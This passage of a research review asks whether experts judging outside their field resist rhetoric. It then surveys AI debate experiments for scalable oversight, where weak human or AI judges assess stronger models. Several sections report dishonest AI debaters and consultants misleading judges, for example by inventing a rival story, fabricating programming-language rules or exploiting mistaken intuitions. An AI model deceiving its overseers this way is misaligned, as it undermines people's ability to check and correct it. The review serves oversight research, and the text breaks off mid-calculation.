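Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430 people in a single online experiment, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Most rated four explanations, one of each type, drawn from the 18 findings in the original study.

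The irrelevant sentence raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Väth and colleagues numbered the levels of expertise from 0 to 5, and in their statistical model the sentence changed the log-odds of a higher rating by

0.326 − 0.446 × (level − 2.223) / 1.454.

The table converts this into odds. For example, a figure of 2.0 means adding the sentence doubled the odds of a person's rating being above any given point on the scale.

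| Level | Expertise | People | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| 1 | High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| 2 | General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| 4 | PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

A chemist or physicist who judges explanations in psychology is outside their field, and based on the model, the sentence seems to have barely affected people with science degrees. Taken at face value, this counts against the premise, because scientific training appears to have helped people judge explanations in a science that wasn't their own.

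However, the model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount from each level to the next. The figure for natural scientists therefore depends partly on people at the levels above and below, and their own ratings might have been closer to those of other graduates. Some of the natural scientists may also have studied biology, which is fairly close to neuroscience. The experiment is better evidence that the effect falls with expertise overall than of where an out-of-field expert belongs on the scale.

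Expertise did not clearly make people better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Some experienced academics gave high marks to explanations that only restated the finding. An expert judge might therefore ignore a debater's technical language and still miss that the argument is circular. The opposing debater could point out the circularity, but nobody did that for the participants in this experiment.

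Väth and colleagues also report a classroom exercise in which 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the irrelevant neuroscience sentence added. The bad explanation averaged close to zero either way. These students were not neuroscientists, but the added sentence seems to have lowered their opinion of the good explanation.

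The students were attending a lecture on good scientific practice at the time, which may have made them unusually suspicious. They also rated only one finding. In the online experiment, the choice of finding affected ratings about as much as whether the explanation was good or bad, so the classroom result may not hold for other findings. Similarly, results from debate experiments that use only a few questions may not hold for other questions.

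### Scientists judging other sciences

Psychologists use the term "reductive information" for detail from a more basic science than the one under discussion, such as neuroscience in an explanation of behavior. An explanation of a biological process can also include chemistry that adds nothing to it. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019) tested whether expertise reduces the appeal of such detail in 580 people with graduate training in one of six sciences or in philosophy.

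This design comes close to testing the premise, because a scientist can be an expert on one explanation and an outsider on the next. The scientists reportedly rated bad explanations from other fields higher when these included irrelevant reductive detail, much as novices had in an earlier study. The effect was weaker for explanations from their own fields. If so, scientific training gave them limited protection outside their own fields, which supports the premise more directly than the results for neuroscientists do.

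The participants were good at telling good explanations from bad ones. Väth and colleagues report that they rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap about three times as wide as in the 2024 experiment. But their ratings of bad explanations had a standard deviation of almost two points, so many individual experts were satisfied with an explanation that explained nothing. A debate that relied on a single judge from this group could easily have drawn one of those experts.

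The comparison with laypeople is less secure. The novices took part in an earlier experiment, and Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues could not reproduce its result in three preregistered attempts with similar and sometimes identical materials (*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, 2025). They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time, for example because readers have grown used to scientific jargon.

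The evidence for neuroscience is stronger. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which covered 60 experiments and 13,800 participants and found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. Because the effect on laypeople is mild, experts can't be much less susceptible, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

### Equations without meaning

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and thought his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 American adults who had postgraduate degrees, mostly master's, and experience of reading research reports. They read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

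Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage |
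|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities, social science, education and similar subjects. It had no detectable effect on people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Medicine fell in between, but 16 people are too few to tell which group it resembles, since the true average for medicine could plausibly lie anywhere from about −6 to 12.

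Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so the people who resisted the equation were generally further from the subject than many of those it impressed. They probably resisted it because they could recognise bad mathematics in any field. Protection therefore seems to depend on knowing the material that the rhetoric imitates, which may come from a different field than the question.

In the glaucoma debate, this would give the ophthalmologist some protection against irrelevant medical detail, even if the question depended entirely on law. But a debater trained against ophthalmologists would learn to use legal language instead of medical detail. Against lawyers, it might do better with meaningless statistics about eye pressure. A fixed test like Eriksson's can therefore make an expert look better protected than they would be against an opponent who adapts.

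General experience of reading academic work did not help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. This counts against the idea that any well-read scholar could judge a technical debate.

Eriksson acknowledges that he didn't test whether mathematical training caused the difference. People who choose science might already differ from people who choose literature. He also recruited only people with postgraduate degrees, so the experiment can't show whether equations impress historians more or less than laypeople.

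### The Dr. Fox lecture

A much older demonstration appears to show that highly trained people will accept nonsense on an unfamiliar subject. In 1970, American university teachers on a course about teaching in the health professions heard a lecture by Dr. Myron L. Fox on "Mathematical game theory as applied to physician education". The organisers introduced Fox as an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke for an hour and took questions for another half hour.

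Fox was an actor, and his lecture was a popular article on game theory that Donald Naftulin and two colleagues had rewritten to include invented terms, faulty reasoning, contradictions and pointless asides. He delivered it with energy and humour. The researchers later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups. The 55 people who filled in a questionnaire across the three groups, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, gave mostly favourable answers. *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) concluded that Fox had seduced his listeners into thinking they had learned something.

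The design cannot support that conclusion. Nobody heard a sensible lecture for comparison, the questionnaire offered only yes or no answers, and the researchers did not test what anyone had learned. People can also enjoy a speaker without believing him. The audience included no laypeople, so the study does not show whether professionals are as easily fooled as laypeople.

*Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016) reviews four decades of follow-up studies, which show more precisely what a lively speaker can achieve. In the first, John Ware and Reed Williams filmed the same actor giving six lectures on one medical topic. He covered many, some or few of the relevant points, and delivered each version once with enthusiasm and once without. Students rated the enthusiastic lectures about equally highly however little they covered, but students scored better on a test afterwards if their lecture had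 covered more.

In a later reanalysis, Marsh and Ware separated the students' ratings of different qualities. The actor's enthusiasm mostly affected how enthusiastic they thought he was, while the content affected how knowledgeable they thought he was. Among students who had been promised money for correct answers on the test, only the content mattered. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's theory, since the reward gave students a reason to attend to what he said. Researchers can also pay debate judges for correct answers on questions with known answers.

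Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students. These students also rated it favourably, but when asked directly whether they had learned anything, most said no. Strømsø points out that about 30% said they had, a substantial minority for a meaningless lecture.

Some of these students already knew about game theory. In conversation, they described the content as meaningless but still found Fox engaging and entertaining. Knowing the subject therefore might not help a debate judge much if the judge only had to say which side performed better, so judges should be instructed to say which answer is correct.

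### Professional judges

Court judges are trained to set aside irrelevant considerations and spend their careers listening to opposing advocates. If experience of judging gave people a general resistance to bad reasons, court judges should have it. Three American studies tested how well their professional skill works in legal and non-legal matters.

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, studied political bias in 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. A person's politics, like rhetoric, can influence a verdict without bearing on whether it is correct. In one problem, participants decided whether a group that had left reusable water containers in the desert had broken an ambiguous law against littering. Some read that the water was for people crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building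 a border fence, but the legal question was the same.

The public's answers to the legal questions varied with their political and cultural outlook, and so did the law students', though slightly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not. But when Kahan and colleagues asked about risks such as climate change and legalising marijuana, the judges were divided along the same cultural lines as the public, so their resistance to bias was limited to legal reasoning.

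The premise predicts this pattern, and a major strength of the study is that it tested professionals and the public together. But it did not test rhetoric. Participants had to apply a rule to facts in the legal problems but only gave an opinion on the risks. Judges might have been less biased about climate change if they had heard evidence from two sides and had to write a decision. The law students' results also suggest that a short legal course would not give an ophthalmologist the resistance that judges and lawyers acquire over years of practice.

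American judges often have to assess science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it, and many states adopted similar rules. The Court suggested that judges consider whether a test could show the theory to be false, how often the method gives wrong results, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it.

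*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about these criteria. Most supported their role as gatekeepers, but only about 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and about 4% of error rates. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better. Those two criteria concern what other scientists think of the work, so a judge can apply them without being able to evaluate it. They are better cues than fluency or jargon, but they still substitute for checking the content.

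About half of the judges said their education had not prepared them adequately for the range of scientific evidence they faced. Many of them, then, knew they were outside their field, which complicates the premise that experts fail to notice this. They still had to rule on the evidence, like a debate judge whose protocol does not let them refer a question to someone else.

In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000), Florida judges read about a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff wanted to present an expert's psychological study. The study was sound in some versions, while in others it lacked a control group, had a confounding factor, or let the experimenter's expectations influence the results. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Neither the study's quality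 nor its publication affected whether the judges would admit it.

The judges didn't act on the flaws, which supports the view that legal expertise doesn't transfer to scientific method. But if people who can't check content fall back on cues, we would expect a cue as obvious as publication to influence the judges, and it didn't. Perhaps they relied on something that stayed the same in every version, such as the expert's credentials or their own attitude to psychology. Unlike a debate judge, they also had no opposing side to point out the missing control group.

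### What "as exposed as a layperson" would require

The most direct way to test whether out-of-field experts are as susceptible to rhetoric as laypeople is to give both groups the same debates in two versions that differ only in their rhetoric, and measure how far their verdicts shift. The test should also include specialists, to check that knowledge of the field reduces the shift at all. If the rhetoric moved laypeople by 9 percentage points, out-of-field experts by 8 and specialists by 2, out-of-field experts would be roughly as susceptible as laypeople. If the out-of-field experts moved by 5 points instead, their expertise would have given them about half of the specialists' protection.

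A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one would not show that none exists. With 370 people in each group, each judging one debate, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' shifts would be about 8 points either way, almost as large as the entire effect in the example. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 1,500 people in each group, and that many ophthalmologists would be hard to recruit. It would be more practical to have each expert judge several debates, some in their own field and some outside it, so that researchers could compare the same person in both situations.

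Accuracy also needs to be measured separately. Two groups could be equally susceptible to rhetoric while one gives more correct verdicts, because its members can check more of the other claims in the debate. The ophthalmologist might be as easily swayed by legal jargon as a layperson and still judge a mixture of medical and legal disputes more accurately.

The next table shows which of these groups the main studies included.

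| Study | Laypeople | Experts outside the field | Experts in the field | Irrelevant influence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and colleagues (2008) | Yes | No | Yes | Neuroscience |
| Hopkins and colleagues | In an earlier study | Yes | Yes | Detail from a more basic science |
| Väth and colleagues | Yes | Science graduates | Yes | Neuroscience |
| Eriksson | No | Yes | People trained in mathematics or science | An equation |
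| Kahan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on risks | Yes, on law | Political outlook |
| Kovera and McAuliff | No | Yes | No | Publication status |

Only two of these studies compare laypeople, experts within their field, and experts outside it, and both have limitations. Kahan and colleagues found judges about as divided as the public on questions outside the law, but did not vary the rhetoric. Väth and colleagues did vary it, but their out-of-field group was a broad category of science graduates. Their model suggests that these graduates were less susceptible to rhetoric than people without scientific training.

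There is therefore fairly good evidence that knowledge protects people within its own field, and several studies suggest that much of this protection disappears outside it. It is unproven that experts outside their field are no better off than laypeople, and whether they are probably depends on the rhetoric. A mathematician will notice a meaningless equation in a debate about sociology, but may have no advantage over a layperson against a misleading account of a court ruling. None of the experiments on neuroscience or equations gave participants an opponent who could explain why the added sentence was irrelevant.

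## How a non-expert can choose between two opposed experts

An ophthalmologist who can't tell which legal argument in the glaucoma debate is right might still work out which debater to believe. When two doctors disagree, patients similarly have to choose between them without learning medicine first. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether such choices are better than guesses. More recently, researchers have measured how well people and AI models make them when judging debates.

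### The expert dilemma

Courts face this problem whenever each side brings its own expert witness. Learned Hand, later one of America's best-known judges, described it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. Jurors have to choose between two statements, each based on experience they don't share. Hand objected that jurors need experts "just because they are incompetent for such a task", a line that *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes more than a century later.

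Hand thought the use of rival expert witnesses was an anomaly that had survived for historical reasons. Early courts had sometimes picked jurors who knew the subject from experience, or called in skilled people whose opinion the court could adopt or ignore. Choosing an ophthalmologist to judge a debate about glaucoma is like picking a knowledgeable juror, and it has the same limit, because each knows only one class of facts.

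Giving the decision to a judge doesn't remove the difficulty. The philosopher Susan Haack's *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* compares Hand's argument with Justice Stephen Breyer's worry that *Daubert* requires judges to make subtle scientific decisions. In the survey of state judges, only about 5% clearly understood falsifiability, which suggests that Breyer was right to worry.

Saks (2023) calls this problem the "expert dilemma" and considers falling back on a witness's credibility more of an illusion than a solution. The law also uses cross-examination and the oath, and debate has a counterpart to each. The opponent cross-examines, and the judge can punish a debater caught lying, much as perjury law punishes a witness who lies under oath. Both work only if the judge can recognise a lie once the opponent has exposed it.

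In a 1998 article on "intellectual due process", the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued that a court owes the parties a decision based on reasons, and he doubted that a judge who doesn't understand the science can give one. Such a judge lacks the knowledge to second-guess the science, and general rules of good reasoning seldom show which of two competent scientists is right. The witnesses' behavior can mislead, because a confident manner is easy to learn, and comparing credentials doesn't help if both witnesses have excellent ones. The judge might still reach the right verdict, but only by luck. Brewer concluded that whoever has the legal authority to decide must also be competent in the science.

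That remedy is hard to apply to a question that needs two fields, since the ophthalmologist is competent in only one of them. But a debate judge can meet a lower standard than a court, because nobody owes the losing debater a reasoned decision. A judge who reliably picks the right side is good enough, even if they can't fully explain why.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman traces the problem back to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. He is more hopeful than Hand or Brewer, and compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on experts and proposes five sources of evidence:

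- the experts' arguments, including how well each one answers the other's objections
- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to assess experts think of them, which includes their credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice who does not understand a technical argument can sometimes still see that one expert has answered every objection and the other has not. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. For example, people who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an expert predicted.

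Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Bayes' theorem shows why:

new odds = old odds × P(second expert agrees | claim true) / P(second expert agrees | claim false).

Suppose a novice is 80% sure of a claim after hearing one expert, or odds of 4 to 1. A second expert, working independently, would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That expert's agreement multiplies the odds by four, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A student who repeats whatever the first expert says would endorse the claim either way, so the student's agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

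In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that people use these sources but doubts that they can do what Goldman wants. A smooth rebuttal shows that a speaker knows the subject and argues well, so a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who isn't a skilled debater. Independence is hard to assess because scientists properly rely on one another's work, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on it too much. For example, people who reject climate science often accept that most climate scientists agree, but attribute the agreement to groupthink.

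Levy thinks the five sources help people who already trust some speakers extend that trust to new ones, but don't help someone who has no idea whom to trust. He allows that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. The case for debate rests partly on the same idea, since debate is supposed to reduce a large question to a small disagreement.

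### When both experts are the same model

In many debate experiments, both debaters are copies of one AI model. Carro and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides. The two debaters have the same abilities and access to the same evidence, and chance decides which one defends the true answer. Most of Goldman's sources of evidence then give a judge no reason to favour either side.

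| Source of evidence | Two human experts | Two copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and rebuttals | May differ because one is the better debater | Differ despite equal skill |
| Agreement of others | Useful if independent | More copies add little |
| Credentials | May differ | Identical |
| Interests | May differ | Both gain by winning |
| Track record | May differ | Identical |

A model's track record shows how much to trust it when it answers freely, but it doesn't help a judge choose between two copies of the model when a researcher has assigned them opposing answers. If the judge consulted more copies, they would tend to repeat the model's mistakes, and models from other companies might share some of them. Human specialists would be more independent, but a judge who consulted them would no longer be deciding alone.

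Both experts have interests that can distort what they tell the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* points out that an expert whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a non-expert has an incentive to be as persuasive as possible. Persuasiveness becomes a worse guide to quality as problems get larger and harder to inspect. But if a debater admits something that damages its own case, the judge has good reason to believe it, because the admission goes against this incentive.

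That leaves mainly the arguments, which Levy considers a poor guide because they reveal skill at debating. His objection is weaker when the debaters are copies of the same model, because they are equally skilled. If one argues better, its answer is probably easier to defend. In a good debate that is the true answer, but an answer can also be easier to defend because it fits what the judge already believes. For example, if two equally skilled debaters tried to persuade an ophthalmologist about ordinary medical practice, the one whose answer fit the ophthalmologist's existing beliefs would have an easier job.

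### Judges who lacked a text

The best-known experiments created experts by giving the debaters something to read that the judge couldn't see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's student debate team. Judges read the arguments and short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. After each round they stated a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. Their score was

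log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability they gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once at 50% scored −1, and one who continued twice and reached 90% on the correct answer scored about −0.25.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong and attributed the error to rhetoric and style in 8% of them, or about two debates. Much more often, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%) or the dishonest one had exploited a mistaken intuition (29%). Judges usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, but a dishonest debater could win by convincing the judge that the honest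 one had lied.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations. It was also so bad at lying that judges were right more often with dishonest consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%).

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested human and AI judges on the same kind of story questions, with different AI debaters, and found that the debaters did help.

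| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap between their score without debate and their score with the story. People who read the stories scored 89% in earlier research, which would mean debate closed nearly all of the gap for human judges. That is probably an overestimate, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly.

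They also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one most likely to persuade the judge. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate ones with more persuasive consultants. Models also argued more persuasively for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and the difference was greater among the more persuasive models. This supports the idea that when two debaters are equally skilled, the one with the better argument is more likely to be right, at least if the judge can trust the quotations. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

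### Why a missing text differs from a missing field

A judge who hasn't read a story still knows how to read one, so in Ballantyne's terms the judge lacks evidence but not skill. The debaters can supply the missing evidence by quoting the story. Michael and colleagues note that if a debate could go on forever, the debaters could reveal the entire story and the judge would know as much as they do.

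The gap is harder to close in a debate about law, because quoting more rulings doesn't teach the ophthalmologist how to weigh them. Genuine quotations can also mislead. A debater could quote the trial court and the appeal court in *Helling v. Carey*, which both ruled for the defense, and software would confirm that the quotations were accurate. The ophthalmologist would also need to know that a higher court had overturned both rulings.

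Even the story experiments depended heavily on the software. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a rival story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out. Like Michael and colleagues, they say that an expert can have advantages over a judge besides access to a text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested other kinds of gap between judges and debaters, using AI models as the judges. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had a passage that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and university-level science, everyone had the same information, but the judge was usually a weaker model than the debaters.

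Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy was easy to beat because half the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked a passage, but offered little or no improvement when the judge could see everything. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training may partly explain this, since developers mostly train models to answer questions and seldom to judge debates. Still, debate helped judges who lacked information much more than judges who lacked ability.

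In another version of the experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use these systems. Judges who heard a single consultant were as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. Judges who heard a debate were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, although slightly less likely to accept it when it was right.

### People who can't program judging code

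A research group at New York University tried to test debate on people with no background in the field being debated. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small trials in which five people with no programming experience read a short program and decided which of two results it would produce. They could question the AI debaters and search the web. Each trial had ten debates and ten consultancies.

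Judges were right in eight of the ten debates in each trial. They did better in consultancies, with ten out of ten in the first trial and nine in the second. The post doesn't count this against debate, because the test needed AI systems that could mislead a novice, and these systems were bad at lying. GPT-4 defended wrong answers with vague talk of "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, and Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at deception.

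The judges' explanations are more informative than their scores. Some judges worked through the program themselves, and others relied on contradictions. One noticed that a debater had called its own answer implausible, and another noticed that a debater had argued for its opponent's answer. Such damaging admissions remain useful when both debaters are copies of each other. Other cues were harder to interpret. One judge took a consultant's refusal to explain itself as a sign of lying, while another trusted a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question.

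Both mistakes in the first trial's debates concerned the same program. It looks like the standard method for writing a number in another base, except that one line subtracts the base instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222, while the standard method would return 22, which was one of the two answers. A programmer who reads carefully will see this. A novice who hears that the program converts numbers to base 3 could look up the conversion, find that it is 22 and feel sure of the wrong answer. The ophthalmologist who applies ordinary medical practice to a legal question makes a similar mistake.

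The judges seldom searched the web, and their searches were usually poor. Some searched for a variable name, which the programmer had made up, because they couldn't tell it from a term in the programming language. Looking something up takes some knowledge of the field, which limits how much web access can protect a non-expert. The author adds that a capable liar could invent a consistent but false set of rules for the language, much as Khan and colleagues feared a debater could invent a story.

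### Judges who began with an opinion

People often already have a view about medicine or technology, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, and judged the claim again.

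Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most of the public, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They designed the experiment so that about half the judges in each group would start with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge read one debate or questioned one consultant. The table shows how often judges in both studies were right before and after the debate or consultation.

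| Judges | Protocol | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate mainly protected people who were already right. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

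Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. If their confidence ratings are treated as probabilities, someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

Carro and colleagues' human judges improved by 16 points after a debate, more than chance would easily explain. But only 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) ended with the correct answer, and with a margin of error of about ten points either way, their true accuracy could be close to 50%. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so judges who forgot their first answer and guessed again would have improved. The consultancy group started ten points higher, which makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable.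 Combining several judges' votes gave better results than relying on individuals.

Confident verdicts were less reliable in Carro and colleagues' study than in the story experiments. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, people were right in 94% of the remaining debates. With the same cut-off, Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time. A model trained only on these judges' confident verdicts would therefore still have been trained on many wrong answers.

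The topics in this experiment are more like a field the judge doesn't know than a story is, and the debaters had no document hidden from the judge. But most questions were factual and required little technical reasoning. The researchers wrote the true and false statements, and no specialists checked them. The debaters also weren't trained against human judges, so their arguments may have been less manipulative than those of fully trained debaters.

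AI judges gained less than people from reading debates. When researchers had not planted a belief in the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack and less when it has to change an existing belief. This would explain why people, who knew little about these subjects, benefited more than models whose training data probably included the relevant facts.

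### When the judge knows what the model thinks

Most of these experiments hide which answer the AI favours. A judge overseeing a real system might know its answer and might assume that a capable system is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with 192 people who each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question an OpenAI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was correct on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

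People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the AI, which improved their accuracy on the questions it had got wrong but reduced it on the others.

A debate judge needs to do more than outperform an unaided layperson. If a system answers 95% of questions correctly and the judge is right in 85% of debates, the judge's verdicts are less accurate than the system's answers. Oversight is still valuable if the judge catches the errors in the remaining 5%, especially if they are deliberate, so researchers need to report the judge's accuracy on those questions separately.

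Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the AI had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions, combined useful information from several questions, or both. These are general skills that an expert might bring from another field. But tests of general reasoning predicted accuracy poorly. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, and had no clear relationship with two other reasoning tests. Each person answered only four questions, so the accuracy scores were too noisy to show a strong correlation even if one existed.

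Checking facts independently can also give false reassurance. In a second experiment, people could research GPT-4's longer answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

### Checking a critic or taking its word

Hand's jurors could only believe or disbelieve an expert, but sometimes a non-expert can check what the expert says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that debate helps mainly when the judge can do this. In this May 2026 study, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

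Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy on three of the five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. On those three pairs, the judge approved fewer incorrect solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through the program to see whether it did. In the two pairs of models where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked much less and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were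 testimony. Elasky and Nakasako, who co-wrote the paper, also found no meaningful benefit from debate in a related study with two other pairs of small models.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and code is unusually easy to check. But the results raise doubts about how much a judge can learn from experts' replies to each other, which Goldman counts as evidence. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, and that benefit depended on whether the critic gave the judge something to test.

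An ophthalmologist can test a claim about eye pressure against what they know. If the critic claims that a court once found a whole profession's practice negligent, the ophthalmologist can look up the ruling to confirm it exists. Deciding whether it applies to the present case is harder, and the ophthalmologist may have to take one debater's word for it.

None of these experiments had specialists, out-of-field experts and laypeople judge the same debates, so it is still unclear how much better an ophthalmologist would do than a layperson. Most used non-expert judges or AI models. Without specialists' scores, it is also hard to say whether 57.6% on Carro and colleagues' questions is a poor result or close to the best a judge could do from so short a debate. Khan and colleagues could calculate how far debate had closed the gap because they had informed judges' scores on the same stories.

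## Debates that span several fields

The remaining premise of the argument against relying on a single expert is that important debates span several fields. Ballantyne lists questions about rationality, knowledge, God and ethics on which philosophers now have to take account of psychology, physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience. He gives no figure for how common such questions are.

Even when a question spans several fields, the crux that decides the debate may fall in just one of them. The judge's reliability then depends on which field that is and how well they judge in it. A simple model, with percentages that are only illustrative, shows how much difference this makes.

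### A model with one judge

Suppose a question rests on *k* claims, each from a different field. Suppose also that a specialist in one of the fields judges claims correctly 95% of the time in that field and 60% of the time in the others, where they do no better than a layperson. The 60% is close to the 57.6% that Carro and colleagues' non-expert judges reached after a debate. The 95% is generous, since people who had read the stories in the earlier question-answering research scored 89%.

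If there are three fields and the judge has to get all three claims right without help, the chances are

specialist: 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 34%

layperson: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%.

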